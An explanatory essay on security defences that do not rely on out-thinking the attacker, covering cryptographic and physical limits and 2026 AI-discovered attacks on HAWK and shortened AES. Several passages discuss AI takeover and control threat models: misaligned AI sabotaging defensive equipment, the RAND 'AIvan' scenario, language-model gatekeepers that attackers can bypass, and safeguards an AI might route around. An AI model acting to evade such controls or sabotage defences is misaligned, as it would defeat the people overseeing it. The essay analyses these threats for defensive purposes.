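# Defences that do not depend on out-thinking the attacker

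## What it means for a defence not to depend on out-thinking the attacker

Some computer defences work by judging whether something is an attack. A spam filter compares each incoming message with earlier fraud, so when swindlers find a new style, their messages get through until the filter's makers catch up. An intrusion detector, which watches network traffic for signs of a break-in, has the same weakness. Other defences don't involve any such judgement. A long random key (the secret number that turns an encrypted message back into a readable one) works the same way whoever is trying to guess it. Similarly, if no wire or radio link joins a pump's controller to the internet, nobody can send it commands from there, however good they are at writing malicious software.

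Advances in AI make the difference more pressing, because the attacker may have the better AI. Capability lag is how far the defenders' best AI system trails the attacker's. For a filter or a detector, this lag leads fairly directly to break-ins. Andrew Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, points out that defensive systems learn from data, and that there is always less data about newly invented tactics. In *The Intersection of Encryption and AI*, a column of June 2026, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier writes that AI is superhuman at finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them, and that a similar ability to write repairs is "probably coming".

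In July 2025, Vitalik Buterin and Daniel Kokotajlo disagreed about how far defenders can fall behind an attacker without losing. Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives by 2027 and the future of civilisation depends on how it behaves. Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argued in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that if the world's strongest AI could turn fields into factories by 2030, the second strongest could surely fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters by then. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, feared that defenders even six months behind would lose, because the stronger system might think of a strategy they had missed or find a way to sabotage their countermeasures. Tom Davidson replied under the same post that broad physical infrastructure takes years to roll out, and that a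 six-month lag "seems fine" compared with such delays.

The two seem to have different defences in mind. Kokotajlo's worry looks exactly right for defences that work by anticipating the attack, but once protective equipment is installed, the age of the defenders' AI hardly matters, though it did matter earlier. Abram Demski objected in the same thread that AI systems would produce the defensive equipment in this scenario, and that misaligned ones could fail to produce it or produce poor versions. So a defence that operates without relying on intelligence can still depend on it heavily at the design stage.

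### Proof, conjecture, physics and scarcity

An intelligence-independent defence is one that an attacker cannot defeat by thinking alone. The attacker also needs energy, matter, access, time, or a false assumption by the defender. Such a defence is not necessarily unbreakable, since anyone with bolt cutters can defeat a padlock, and its value depends on what it relies on.

Sometimes it is possible to prove that a defence does not depend on out-thinking the attacker. Suppose a bank issues random four-digit PINs, and its cash machines keep the card after three wrong entries. A thief with a stolen card has 3 chances in 10,000 of guessing the PIN, and cleverness cannot improve those odds, because nothing the thief can learn about the owner helps predict the number. The proof assumes that the PIN is random, which it is not if the owner picked a birthday, and that the machine counts wrong entries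 correctly.

Proofs can protect messages too. Suppose Alice wants to send Bob a yes or a no, and they have already met and tossed a coin in private. If it landed heads, she sends the opposite of what she means. An eavesdropper who intercepts "yes" learns nothing about her meaning, since heads and tails were equally likely. Cryptographers call this information-theoretic security. The secrecy holds against unlimited computing power because the intercepted data does not determine the message. The one-time pad extends this method to messages of any length by using a new toss for every bit. Hardly anybody uses it for banking, because Alice and Bob must share as many secret tosses as the bits they will ever send, and can never reuse one.

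Online banking relies instead on encryption that rests on a conjecture. The padlock symbol in a browser marks a connection protected by short keys, which an eavesdropper could in principle recover given enough computing steps. The work factor is the number of steps the best known attack needs, and for a sound cipher it is enormous. A faster attack may exist, however. The belief that no efficient method exists for the underlying mathematical problem is called a hardness assumption, and nobody has proved the ones in common use. Decades of failed attempts by capable people are good evidence for them, but only about the methods those people thought of. Lohn says that a sufficiently intelligent AI could break current encryption unless its users move to provably secure approaches. Of the four foundations, this is the one where a single new idea could do the most damage without any physical action.

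Keeping passwords in a notebook in a kitchen drawer is a physical defence, because an attacker on another continent can't read them without getting somebody into the kitchen or persuading the owner to read them aloud. The industrial equivalent is the air gap, which means that a system has no wired or wireless network connection to the outside. Engineers use air gaps mostly to protect operational technology (OT), the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and breakers. If a plant has to send readings out but should not take commands in, its operator can fit a data diode, hardware that physically lets data pass in only one direction. A typical design has a light source at the plant's end of an optical fibre and only a light sensor at the other, so an intruder on the sensor's side has no way to transmit back through the fibre.

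The last foundation is scarcity of an input. A car thief with an empty tank can't drive away if the only filling station for miles refuses to serve him, however much he knows about engines. A chokepoint is a stage of supply with so few providers that whoever controls it can deny the product to others. For an attacker that is itself an AI system, the inputs worth controlling are chips and electricity. Unlike a missing cable, scarcity can be partly overcome by using the input more efficiently, as a clever driver gets more miles from each litre. For AI, the relevant quantity is effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. If the software becomes four times as efficient, the attacker has four times as much effective compute from the same number of chips.

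### Why a longer key cancels a faster attacker

Encryption is the clearest case of lag ceasing to matter, because lengthening a key adds far more work for the attacker than for the defender. A key of *n* bits is one of 2ⁿ possibilities, and an attacker who can only guess must try half of them on average. As Schneier explains, one more bit adds slightly to the defender's work and doubles the attacker's. Going from 128 bits to 256 at most doubles the defender's work, by his approximation, but multiplies the number of guesses by 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

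Capability lag can also be measured in bits. If the attacker's machines guess a million times faster than the designers allowed for, 20 extra bits restore the old margin, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. A billionfold speedup takes 30 bits. In general, the defender needs log₂ *L* extra bits to offset an advantage of a factor *L*, which is very few for any plausible *L*. Whether anyone could ever search through all the keys of a 256-bit cipher then depends on physical limits.

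All this assumes that the attacker can do no better than guessing. A mathematical shortcut reduces the exponent. If a method halved the effective length of a 256-bit key, it would undo all the gain from doubling the key from 128 bits.

Ordinary computer security has no such mathematical advantage. Schneier describes it as a fast arms race between new attacks and new defences, in which the balance can shift overnight and shift back the next night. He has complained since 2000 that people expect cryptography to fix problems it does not address, and a 2010 column of his listed some of them: denial-of-service attacks (which flood a server with traffic), defaced websites, stolen card numbers, viruses and worms. None of these requires the attacker to break a cipher. In 2016 he said that mathematics "can't actually secure anything" until somebody writes it into software, runs that software on hardware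 under an operating system, connects it to a network and hands it to users. Each of those steps gives the attacker another opportunity.

### Hard limits, and what remains to be guarded

Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, asks which defences would still work if AI surpassed the best human hackers. He thinks this is plausible because a system could train by fighting simulated battles against itself, and because no human is expert in every branch of the field. But even such a system would face what he calls hard limits. It could not find a random password in fewer guesses, on average, than probability allows, and its computing power would limit how fast it could guess. Bandwidth would limit how fast it could copy data out of a network.

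His most useful example is software with a formal proof of security, such as the operating-system kernel seL4. Such a proof assumes, among other things, that the hardware works as specified. If these assumptions hold, even a superintelligent attacker cannot break the software directly, so the defenders have the smaller job of protecting the assumptions.

How much smaller depends on the trusted computing base, the hardware and software that must behave correctly for a security guarantee to hold. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the no-execute bit, a marking on a region of memory that makes the processor always treat the contents as data and never run them as instructions. The paper contrasts this with a gatekeeper built on a language model, which might correctly refuse forbidden requests 99% of the time.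 An attacker with a hundred independent attempts would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting past that gatekeeper at least once, and real attackers do better because they search for the inputs most likely to fool it. Including such a model in the trusted computing base therefore reintroduces capability lag.

Hard limits also differ in how much they protect. Over a link that carries one bit per second, copying a terabyte would take some 250,000 years, but a 256-bit key would take only a little over four minutes, so the same bandwidth limit is worthless for protecting the key.

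### Going around the barrier

The main objection to this approach is that a smarter attacker may be able to get around a limit without breaking it. Lohn largely concedes this. He thinks an AI is unlikely to overturn the mathematics of information, and more likely to find unanticipated ways to invalidate the assumptions behind a limit or behind the system that relies on it.

*Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, by Vermeer and Heitzenrater, summarises a report for the think tank RAND that still tries to build on such limits. In the scenario, Alice and Bob exchange a message while an AI called AIvan tries to read it. As AIvan's assumed powers grow, from discovering stored keys to inventing new physics, the pair add layers of defence. They take the keys offline, shield the room against radio signals, change to ciphers designed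 to resist quantum computers, and finally fall back on a one-time pad. Each layer is meant to make the attacker use more time, computing power or energy, and to raise the odds that somebody notices, though Vermeer and Heitzenrater do not promise that any of them is invulnerable.

*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the Stuxnet malware crossed an air gap and that human manipulation gets people past shielded rooms and cryptography. If attackers of human intelligence have done this, it argues, nobody should expect the same safeguards to hold by default against a superintelligence.

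That seems correct as a warning to anyone running such a system, but it is weaker as an argument against the underlying limits, because the attacker in these examples used a carrier or a person and did not overcome any physical or mathematical limit. The disagreement is therefore about whether defenders can make the people and the surroundings anywhere near as strong as the barrier. Vermeer and Heitzenrater propose requiring several people to approve a sensitive action. If an attacker has a one-in-ten chance of persuading each approver, the chance of persuading three is one in a thousand, provided the approvers are independent. They may not be, since one well-made deception might fool all three. The forum essay is more favourable to this part of the RAND work than to any other, but says only that its author would be excited if it were true.

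### Defensive acceleration, and the matter of cost

Buterin's d/acc programme (decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration) centres on defences that favour the defender. *d/acc* (2025) proposes speeding up technologies that protect people in the physical, biological, cyber and information domains, in ways that do not give more power to a central authority. The tools should keep people safe without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge".

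Only part of this is intelligence-independent in the sense used here. An air filter removes a cleverly designed virus much as it removes an ordinary one of the same size. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let a person prove a statement (such as that she is over 18) without revealing anything else, rest on mathematics. But Buterin also includes prediction markets and Community Notes, the crowd-written corrections on social media, and those depend on human judgement, which a persuasive enough attacker might corrupt.

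The criticism he found most compelling came from AI safety researchers. They argued that if strong AI is three years away and superintelligence another three, there is no time to build these defences, and somebody has to slow the dangerous work down as well. One of his answers is to make the owners of equipment liable when an AI hacks it and uses it to do catastrophic harm, which would give them a reason to secure their systems now.

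Buterin prefers to "armor the sheep" rather than hunt down the wolves. Kokotajlo agrees that armour is better where one can have it, but objects that it is not always feasible. Societies deal with murder by catching murderers because they cannot keep everyone in body armour all the time. A defence can be sound and still be one that nobody will pay for or put up with. Lohn lists the frustration of remembering thirty passwords, and of working in air-gapped facilities, among the burdens of living with strong attackers.

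Anyone weighing a defence of this kind has to ask what it relies on, what a more intelligent attacker could do about that, and how much work it takes to maintain. The notebook in the drawer relies on paper having no network connection. A cleverer attacker could only target the owner, who has to walk to the kitchen to use it. A company with two hundred unconnected pumping stations has to send out a crew in a van, at any hour, every time a setting needs to change.

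## Physical limits on searching for a 256-bit key

A computer that tries every key has to keep overwriting its memory, and erasing memory uses energy. This lets us estimate the energy needed to search all 2²⁵⁶ keys (about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷) without knowing what kind of machine is used. It is far more than the Sun will ever emit. However, a physicist found a gap in this argument in the 1970s.

### The heat from an erased bit

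Rolf Landauer's 1961 paper *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* explained why erasing a bit must give off heat. He pictured a bit as a particle in one of two neighbouring valleys, with the left valley representing 0 and the right representing 1. Someone who knows the particle is on the left can push it over the ridge and recover all the energy as it descends on the right. But a computer resets a bit to 1 with the same operation whatever the bit held before, and no frictionless push can bring the particle to rest on the right from both starting points. If one could, the reversed motion would lead from one resting place to two different ones, which the laws of mechanics rule out. The reset therefore needs friction, which produces heat.

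Erasing a bit takes at least *kT* ln 2 joules, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and *T* is the temperature of the surroundings. This minimum is lower in colder surroundings, so suppose the attacker works at 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of empty space. Going colder would take a refrigerator, which would use up the energy saved. At 3 kelvin, the minimum is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 3 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²³ joules per erased bit.

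Suppose also that the machine erases only one bit for each key it tries. This assumption favours the attacker, since testing a key on a real cipher takes thousands of bit operations. The full search then takes about 3 × 10⁵⁴ joules. The Sun emits about 1.2 × 10³⁴ joules a year, so the search would need its entire output for roughly 3 × 10²⁰ years, some twenty billion times the age of the universe. On average an attacker will find the key halfway through, but this makes no practical difference.

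For a 128-bit key, the same calculation gives about 10¹⁶ joules, or 3 terawatt-hours, which a one-gigawatt power station generates in about four months. At room temperature the search needs a hundred times as much energy, or a year's output from thirty such stations. Landauer's bound therefore does not rule out a search for a 128-bit key. The key is protected because nobody can build a machine anywhere near as efficient as the bound allows, but this protection weakens as engineering improves. A machine that used a billionth of a joule on each key would need about three billion years of the world's present electricity generation.

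### Computing without erasing

Landauer considered machines that never erase anything, but dismissed them as useless because they would fill up with intermediate results. In 1973 Charles Bennett found a way to avoid this. Bennett explains in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* that a programmer can rewrite any deterministic computation as steps that can each be undone, provided the machine keeps a copy of its input. The rewritten version need not take much more time or memory. A machine searching for a key could test a candidate, record the result, run the test backwards to clear its workspace, and go on to the next candidate. The heat from each step then tends to zero as the machine runs more slowly. Real computers are nowhere near this limit, though Bennett points out that cells seem to come close to it when they copy DNA into RNA.

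Landauer (1994), in *Zig-Zag Path to Understanding*, wrote that most of the initially plausible conjectures about the physical limits of information handling had turned out to be wrong, and he listed some mistakes of his own. John von Neumann speculated in the 1950s that every logical operation must dissipate *kT* ln 2 of energy, which Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, says proved to be false. The minimum energy for erasing a bit still holds, but a computation can be done without erasing bits. A very intelligent attacker might well get around a supposed hard limit in the same way, by finding a method that avoids the step that the limit applies to.

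Reversible machines still face a limit on speed. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a quantum system with average energy *E* takes at least πħ/2*E* seconds to change into a clearly distinguishable state, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant (about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds). A computer can therefore perform at most 2*E*/πħ operations per second, however many processors it has. Lloyd applied this limit to a hypothetical one-kilogram "ultimate laptop" that has converted all its mass into usable energy, and found that it could do 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. At one operation per key, trying every 256-bit key would take this laptop about 7 × 10¹⁸ years.

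A computer with the mass of the Earth, working at the same speed limit, would finish the search in 36 seconds, so the limit alone does not protect a 256-bit key.

The bigger obstacle is again heat, because every machine makes errors, and correcting them means erasing the wrong bits, which releases heat. Lloyd calculates that his one-litre laptop would have to make fewer than one error in 10¹⁰ operations to avoid overheating, and that even then it would have to take in and give off 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the output of the Sun. A cold, slow machine would use much less energy. At 3 kelvin, with the same error rate and one operation per key, the search would take about 3 × 10⁴⁴ joules, or the Sun's total output for nearly 30 billion years. To finish the search with one year of that output, the machine could erase only one bit for every 3 × 10²⁰ keys.

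These calculations show that the search would take energy or matter on an astronomical scale, or a machine that almost never makes a mistake. They do not prove the search impossible, because they set no minimum error rate. A 128-bit key looks much weaker. Lloyd also describes a less extreme computer, a kilogram of ordinary matter that stores a bit on each atomic nucleus and does about 10⁴⁰ operations per second. At one operation per key, it could try every 128-bit key in a thirtieth of a second.

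### Quantum search

Quantum computers could do the same search in far fewer steps. Grover (1996), in *A fast quantum mechanical algorithm for database search*, used the example of a phone directory with *N* names in random order. An ordinary computer has to check *N*/2 entries on average to find the right one, while Grover's method needs only about √*N* steps.

Grover's algorithm runs on a quantum computer, which holds all the candidate keys at once. Each candidate has an amplitude, a number whose square is the probability of getting that candidate when the computer is measured. With four candidates, every amplitude starts at ½. The computer first applies a test that flips the sign of the right candidate's amplitude, which leaves ½, ½, ½ and −½, with an average of ¼. It then reflects each amplitude about the average, so that one above the average moves the same distance below it, and vice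 versa. The three wrong candidates drop to 0 and the right one rises to 1, so a single test is enough to find it. When the number of candidates, *N*, is large, each early round of these two steps adds about 2/√*N* to the right candidate's amplitude, which is close to 1 after about (π/4)√*N* rounds. Further rounds make it fall again.

For a 256-bit key, this comes to about 2.7 × 10³⁸ rounds, or roughly 2¹²⁸. If each round erases one bit, the energy required falls from 3 × 10²⁰ years of sunlight to about 2 terawatt-hours, so the energy requirement no longer protects even the longer key.

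Time still rules out a quantum search for a 256-bit key, because the rounds of Grover's algorithm have to happen one after another. At a billion rounds per second, one machine would need about 8 × 10²¹ years. Zalka proved in *Grover's quantum searching algorithm is optimal* that *S* machines cut the time only by a factor of √*S*, so a million machines are only a thousand times faster than one. For a 128-bit key, at the same speed, one machine would need about 460 years and a million machines less than six months. Anyone worried about quantum search therefore has a good reason to prefer 256-bit keys.

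Bennett, Bernstein and colleagues (1996) proved in *Strengths and Weaknesses of Quantum Computing* that any quantum method needs at least on the order of √*N* queries to find the one right candidate among *N* in a black-box search, meaning one where the machine can submit candidates and learn whether they are right but cannot look at how the test works. Their proof compares a box that accepts a single unknown candidate with one that rejects everything. To succeed, the machine has to end up in clearly different states in the two cases. But each query can only separate the states in proportion to the amplitude on the right candidate, which is small at first because the machine doesn't know where to concentrate it. After *k* queries the distance between the states is at most about 2*k*/√*N* and the chance of success is at most about 4*k*²/*N*, so a good chance of success requires *k* to be at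 least of the order of √*N*.

This left open whether some method could be, say, 10% faster than Grover's. Zalka showed that none can, and Dohotaru (2008) later gave a new proof in *Exact quantum lower bound for Grover's problem*. Under the black-box rule, therefore, greater intelligence cannot give an attacker a faster search than Grover's. But a real cipher's design is normally public, so the cipher is not a black box. Bennett and colleagues stress that they have not ruled out fast quantum methods that use the structure of a problem, and Zalka remarks that analysing the test will often reveal the answer quickly.

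### Links, experiments and forecasts

Physical limits also affect attackers who are not looking for a key. No signal travels faster than light, so a command sent along the Earth's surface from the far side of the planet takes at least 67 milliseconds to arrive. If a factory has a local safety switch that trips within 20 milliseconds of a fault, an attacker that far away cannot react in time to stop it from tripping. The delay does not protect the factory if the attacker has already planted malicious software in the switch.

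Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, gave an exact formula in 1948 for the bandwidth limit that Lohn describes. A link with a bandwidth of *B* hertz can carry at most *B* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*) bits per second without errors, where *S*/*N* is the ratio of signal power to noise power. For a telephone line with 3,000 hertz of bandwidth and a signal a thousand times stronger than the noise, this is about 30,000 bits per second, whatever coding is used. Stealing a terabyte over that line would take eight and a half years. The formula limits information rather than file size, so an attacker who can compress the terabyte to a tenth of its size needs only ten months.

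Physical experiments also take time. An engineer who needs to know whether a seal will survive a year in hot brine can test it for a year, or test it for a month at a higher temperature and rely on a theory to predict the result of the longer test. A more intelligent engineer would need fewer experiments, because they would choose better tests and have a better theory. This limit is therefore much less firm than the others, and it is hard to say how far intelligence could reduce it.

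Chaotic systems are hard to forecast because small errors grow exponentially. Suppose that errors in a weather forecast double every two days. An initial error of a thousandth of a degree will reach about one degree after 20 days, since ten doublings multiply it by 1,024. Thermometers a thousand times more accurate would therefore extend the useful forecast by only about 20 days. Lohn mentions that a limit-breaking AI might conceivably predict chaotic systems, but he doesn't think it likely. But many attacks don't require long forecasts, because the attacker can adjust as events unfold.

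### The claim about infinite intelligence

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Governable AI*, base a safety scheme on the difficulty of searching for keys. They would put a simple rule-checking program between an AI system and the equipment it controls, such as a car's brakes. Digital signatures, which let hardware verify that nobody has altered a piece of software, would stop the AI from replacing the program or its rules. They assume an attacker with "infinite intelligence", which knows the complete design and source code and can work out the best possible attack. They claim that even this attacker could break the cryptography only by exhaustive key search.

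To show how hopeless that would be, Wang and colleagues imagine that each of the world's 8 billion people contributes a 128-core processor running at 3 gigahertz, and that each core tests one key per clock cycle. Together the processors would test about 3 × 10²¹ keys per second. The researchers conclude that finding a 256-bit key would take about 6 × 10⁴⁷ years. They call this the time to try every key, but it is the average time to find the right one, which is half as long. By the same method, finding a 128-bit key would take about 1.8 billion years.

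These figures rule out brute force but not faster methods. Physical laws limit how many steps an attacker can take, but how many steps a problem requires is a mathematical question. For example, 8,051 is the product of two whole numbers greater than 1. Someone who looks for them by trying the prime numbers in order will succeed on the 23rd attempt, with 83. Someone who notices that 8,051 is 90² − 7² can immediately factor it as (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), or 83 × 97. An infinitely intelligent attacker would presumably notice every such shortcut.

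Wang and colleagues name factoring as one of the problems that modern cryptography is built on. The best methods for ordinary computers are so much faster than trying every possibility that designers use numbers thousands of bits long, and a large quantum computer could easily factor those with Shor's algorithm. The claim about exhaustive search is therefore false for one of their own examples.

They do say that the guarantees hold only if the hardness assumptions are valid and the keys don't leak. These conditions make their claim much more defensible, but nearly everything then depends on them. A hardness assumption is least certain against this kind of attacker, because it rests on the failure of less intelligent people to solve the problem.

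Pebblebed, an investment firm, similarly argues in its 2025 essay *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* that people who want to confine a powerful AI should build the obstacles out of computationally hard problems, because computational hardness has a technical definition and intelligence does not. Pebblebed admits that nobody has proved P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems have no quick method of solution even though their answers are quick to check. It says all practical cryptography would break if the conjecture were false.

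Even a proof that P ≠ NP would leave the essay's case incomplete, because it would show that some problems are hard in their worst cases, while a cipher is safe only if nearly every key is hard to find. The recommendation may still be good, but nobody has proved that any cipher with a short, reusable key is safe against an arbitrarily clever attacker.

### Secrecy with nothing to search for

The one-time pad does have such a theorem, which Shannon published in 1949. Suppose Alice wants to tell her broker to HOLD some shares. They have already agreed on a random four-letter key, RCZM. Alice numbers the alphabet from A = 0 to Z = 25 and adds each letter of the key to the matching letter of the message, going back to A after Z. H (7) plus R (17) gives Y (24), and the whole message becomes YQKP. The broker subtracts the key to recover HOLD.

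An eavesdropper with unlimited computing power can try all 456,976 four-letter keys. The key RCZM gives HOLD, GMZE gives SELL, and other keys give every other four-letter word. The keys were all equally likely, so the search gives her no reason to favour one word over another. If she thought beforehand that there was a 70% chance of SELL, she should still think so afterwards. The proof for longer messages is the same. Exactly one key connects each message to each intercepted text, so the intercepted text is equally probable whichever message Alice sent.

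When a page of English is encrypted with a 256-bit key, by contrast, almost every wrong key decrypts it to gibberish. An attacker who could try every key would recognise the right one, so the secrecy depends entirely on the work needed to find it.

The pad works only under strict conditions, one of which is that a key is never reused. If Alice uses RCZM again the next day to send SELL, the result is JGKX. The eavesdropper sees a K in third place in both ciphertexts and knows that the two messages have the same third letter. With longer messages, comparisons like this can reveal almost everything. The pad also protects only secrecy. Someone who already knows that the message is HOLD can alter the intercepted letters so that the broker reads SELL, without needing the key.

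Shannon proved that no cipher can give perfect secrecy with a key shorter than the message. If there are fewer keys than possible messages, some messages could not have produced the intercepted text under any key, and the eavesdropper can rule them out.

Perfect secrecy requires a key at least as long as the message, so two offices that exchange a terabyte a day need a terabyte of fresh random data every day, probably on a disk carried by somebody they trust. A 256-bit key is only 32 bytes long and can protect the same traffic for as long as nobody finds an attack faster than trying every key.

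## The 2026 attacks on HAWK and shortened AES

Sometimes people find an attack that is faster than trying every key, and in 2026 AI systems began to find them too. On 28 July, the AI company Anthropic published two attacks developed by its model Claude Mythos Preview. One weakened HAWK, a candidate for a new US digital signature standard. The other sped up an attack on a shortened version of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most widely used shared-key cipher. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), no software in use has to change, because HAWK was not yet deployed and the attack on AES does not work on the full cipher.

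### The symmetry in HAWK

A digital signature shows that a message came from the holder of a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Browsers rely on signatures to tell a real website from an impostor. A large quantum computer could forge most of the signatures in use today, so in 2022 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for more schemes that would resist such a computer. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026) lists fast signing, fast checking and signatures of only 555 bytes as what made HAWK attractive.

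HAWK relies on a hard problem about lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points, like the corners of the squares on graph paper, but in hundreds of dimensions. Two short arrows at right angles can describe the grid on graph paper, and so can two long, slanting arrows that lead to the same points. Roughly speaking, HAWK's public key gives the lengths and angles of a slanting set of arrows, and the private key shows how to get from the right-angled set to the slanting one. Anyone could work this out from the public key in two dimensions, but nobody knows a quick way to do it in a thousand.

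A symmetry of a lattice is a movement that leaves the grid looking the same, such as a quarter turn of the graph paper. Some symmetries of HAWK's lattice are obvious from the scheme's design and don't help an attacker, but a less obvious one could help a lot. For example, if you reflect graph paper in one of its lines, only the points on that line stay in place, so knowing the reflection turns part of a two-dimensional problem into a one-dimensional one. Before the attack, van Gent and Pulles (2025), in *HAWK*, had proved that an attacker who knew such a symmetry could halve the scheme's security, measured in bits, but it was not known whether an attacker could find one.

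Mythos found one. In their write-up of the attack, Anthropic researchers Straznickas and Weis (2026) show that anyone can use the public key to build a second lattice in which the symmetry appears as a shortest vector (an arrow from the origin to one of the nearest points). Finding shortest vectors is also hard, but for HAWK-*n* the attacker only has to do it in *n*/2 + 1 dimensions, or 257 for HAWK-512.

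For HAWK-256, the smallest version, the work factor fell from an estimated 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸. At a billion steps per second, the attack would take less than five minutes instead of 585 years. But HAWK-256 is only a practice target for cryptanalysts, as The Hacker News (2026) explains, and the versions meant for use are HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024. These are still impractical to attack, because the work grows exponentially with the size of the key. The designers could have restored the old level of security by doubling the key size, but this would have removed much of the reason for choosing HAWK.

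The whole process took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000 at Anthropic's usual prices for model access. Several copies of the model worked together, using mathematical software and a collection of published papers. One copy rejected the key idea as infeasible, another found a way to make it work, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed. The human operator had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices. Their input was mostly advice about keeping track of ideas and choosing software.

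### One guess fewer against AES

AES encrypts data in 16-byte blocks by scrambling each block in repeated steps called rounds. With a 128-bit key, it uses ten rounds. Cryptographers often attack versions with fewer rounds to find out how much safety margin the full cipher has, and Mythos worked on a version with seven.

Its method is a meet-in-the-middle attack, which saves time by using more memory. Suppose somebody encrypts a message with one four-digit key and then encrypts the result with another. There are 100 million pairs of keys to try. But an attacker who has both the original message and the doubly encrypted one can encrypt the original with all 10,000 possible first keys and store the results in a table. The attacker then decrypts the doubly encrypted message with each possible second key until the result matches an entry in the table. This takes at most 20,000 steps.

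The attacks on seven-round AES use a much larger table, which holds fingerprints of the cipher's internal state. In the earlier attack that Mythos improved, one stage involved guessing a value with 256 possibilities and looking up a fingerprint for each guess. Mythos devised a fingerprint that is the same for all 256, just as the side lengths of a triangle identify it whichever way up it is. The new fingerprint takes longer to compute, but Mythos found other savings, and Anthropic puts the overall speedup at 200 to 800 times, depending on how running time is measured.

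Even so, nobody could carry out the attack. It requires the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ blocks of the attacker's choosing with the same key, which would take more than a million billion years at a billion blocks per second.

The full cipher also has three more rounds. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) lists the best known attacks on five, six and seven rounds as taking roughly 2¹⁶, 2⁴⁰ and 2¹⁰⁰ steps. The seventh round therefore multiplies the attacker's work by about 2⁶⁰, while an 800-fold improvement cuts it by a factor of less than 2¹⁰. Attacking even eight rounds would probably take many improvements of that size, or a different kind of idea.

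People contributed less to this attack than to the one on HAWK. The early runs ended with messages that there was nothing easy to find in such a well-studied cipher. A researcher replied with a few short prompts asking for new attacks worth publishing, and the key idea appeared about three days later. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the method was correct. Anyone can test the HAWK attack by running it on the small version, but the AES attack is too slow to run, so confidence in it depends on people having checked the argument properly.

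### The withdrawal of HAWK

HAWK had got through two rounds of public review. In May, NIST (2026) named it as one of nine candidates for the third round. NIST praised HAWK's performance but encouraged more analysis of its security assumptions, particularly for the type of number system HAWK uses. The symmetry that Mythos found comes from that number system.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and posted it to NIST's public mailing list on 28 July. According to Qtonic Quantum (2026), a security company, a cryptographer independently confirmed the result within about five hours, and the designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the post.

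Cong Ling, a cryptographer whose group had been attacking HAWK, wrote on the list that "AI has beaten humans at cryptanalysis". In June he and his co-authors had proposed a method that would recover HAWK keys in polynomial time if four unproven assumptions held, which would have been a far worse break. In the same month that AI produced the real attack on HAWK, Saarinen spent two days trying to implement Ling's method with AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and found that one of the assumptions appeared to fail and that the running time was probably exponential.

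Saarinen also points out that HAWK's designers already knew most of the ingredients of the real attack. This makes the result less impressive as mathematics but more worrying for other schemes. If useful facts about HAWK could be in the literature without anybody combining them, the same is probably true of less-studied schemes.

### What AI systems attacked next

Anthropic reports a larger gain against LEA, an international standard cipher for small devices. The best earlier attack on 13 of its 24 rounds needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages. Mythos found one that needs fewer than 2³⁰ messages and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. Mythos also recovered keys for 6 of the 32 rounds of the Serpent cipher.

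Fluri and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, tested five AI models on 191 cryptographic schemes, most of them entries in past NIST competitions. People had already published practical attacks on 49 of the schemes, and each model broke between 32 and 42 of those. The other 142 had no known practical attack, but each model broke between 6 and 12 of them at full strength. In one of these breaks, two models independently found the same way to recover the whole 128-bit key of SpoC, a scheme for small devices, from two requests to the system. One of those two models also found an attack on an encryption scheme called KINDI that exposed an error in its published security proof. Some of the other breaks relied on gaps in the specification or mistakes in the sample code.

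In November, Liu, Jia and colleagues reported thirteen practical attacks on shortened hash functions in *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (2026). A hash function turns a message of any length into a short fingerprint. One attack solved a public challenge from 2011 by finding a collision, two messages with the same 160-bit fingerprint, under six rounds of Keccak, the design behind the SHA-3 standard, which uses 24 rounds. Another took nine seconds on a laptop to find a collision in a hash function built from seven-round AES, but only because the attacker could choose the starting value, which real systems fix in advance.

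Liu and colleagues say they spent less than $1,000 on AI models for all thirteen results, not counting the computers that ran the attacks. The targets were different, so this does not show that the price of an attack has fallen a hundredfold since July. But anyone can download some of the models they used, so restricting access to the strongest commercial systems would not prevent such research.

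### Sound mathematics used wrongly

A scheme can also fail while the mathematical problem it relies on is still hard. In *AI grinding*, Olejnik, who has no doctorate in cryptography or mathematics, describes letting AI models generate many attack ideas, most of them wrong, and testing them against recently published cryptography. One target was a scheme for computing on encrypted data, published in a cryptography journal in August 2026, and he found a flaw in it on the day he started looking. The scheme hides its private key by adding random noise, but a later step completely removes many of the kinds of noise it allows. In the usual case, anyone can then calculate the private key from the public one.

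Another example was a commitment scheme, which is like sealing a message in an envelope to be opened later. The equation for checking the envelope includes a multiplier that the sender chooses, and the scheme does not forbid zero. With a multiplier of zero, the equation becomes 0 = 0, so the sender can claim that the envelope contained any message. We learn nothing from either failure about the underlying lattice problems, because the mistakes were in how the designers used them.

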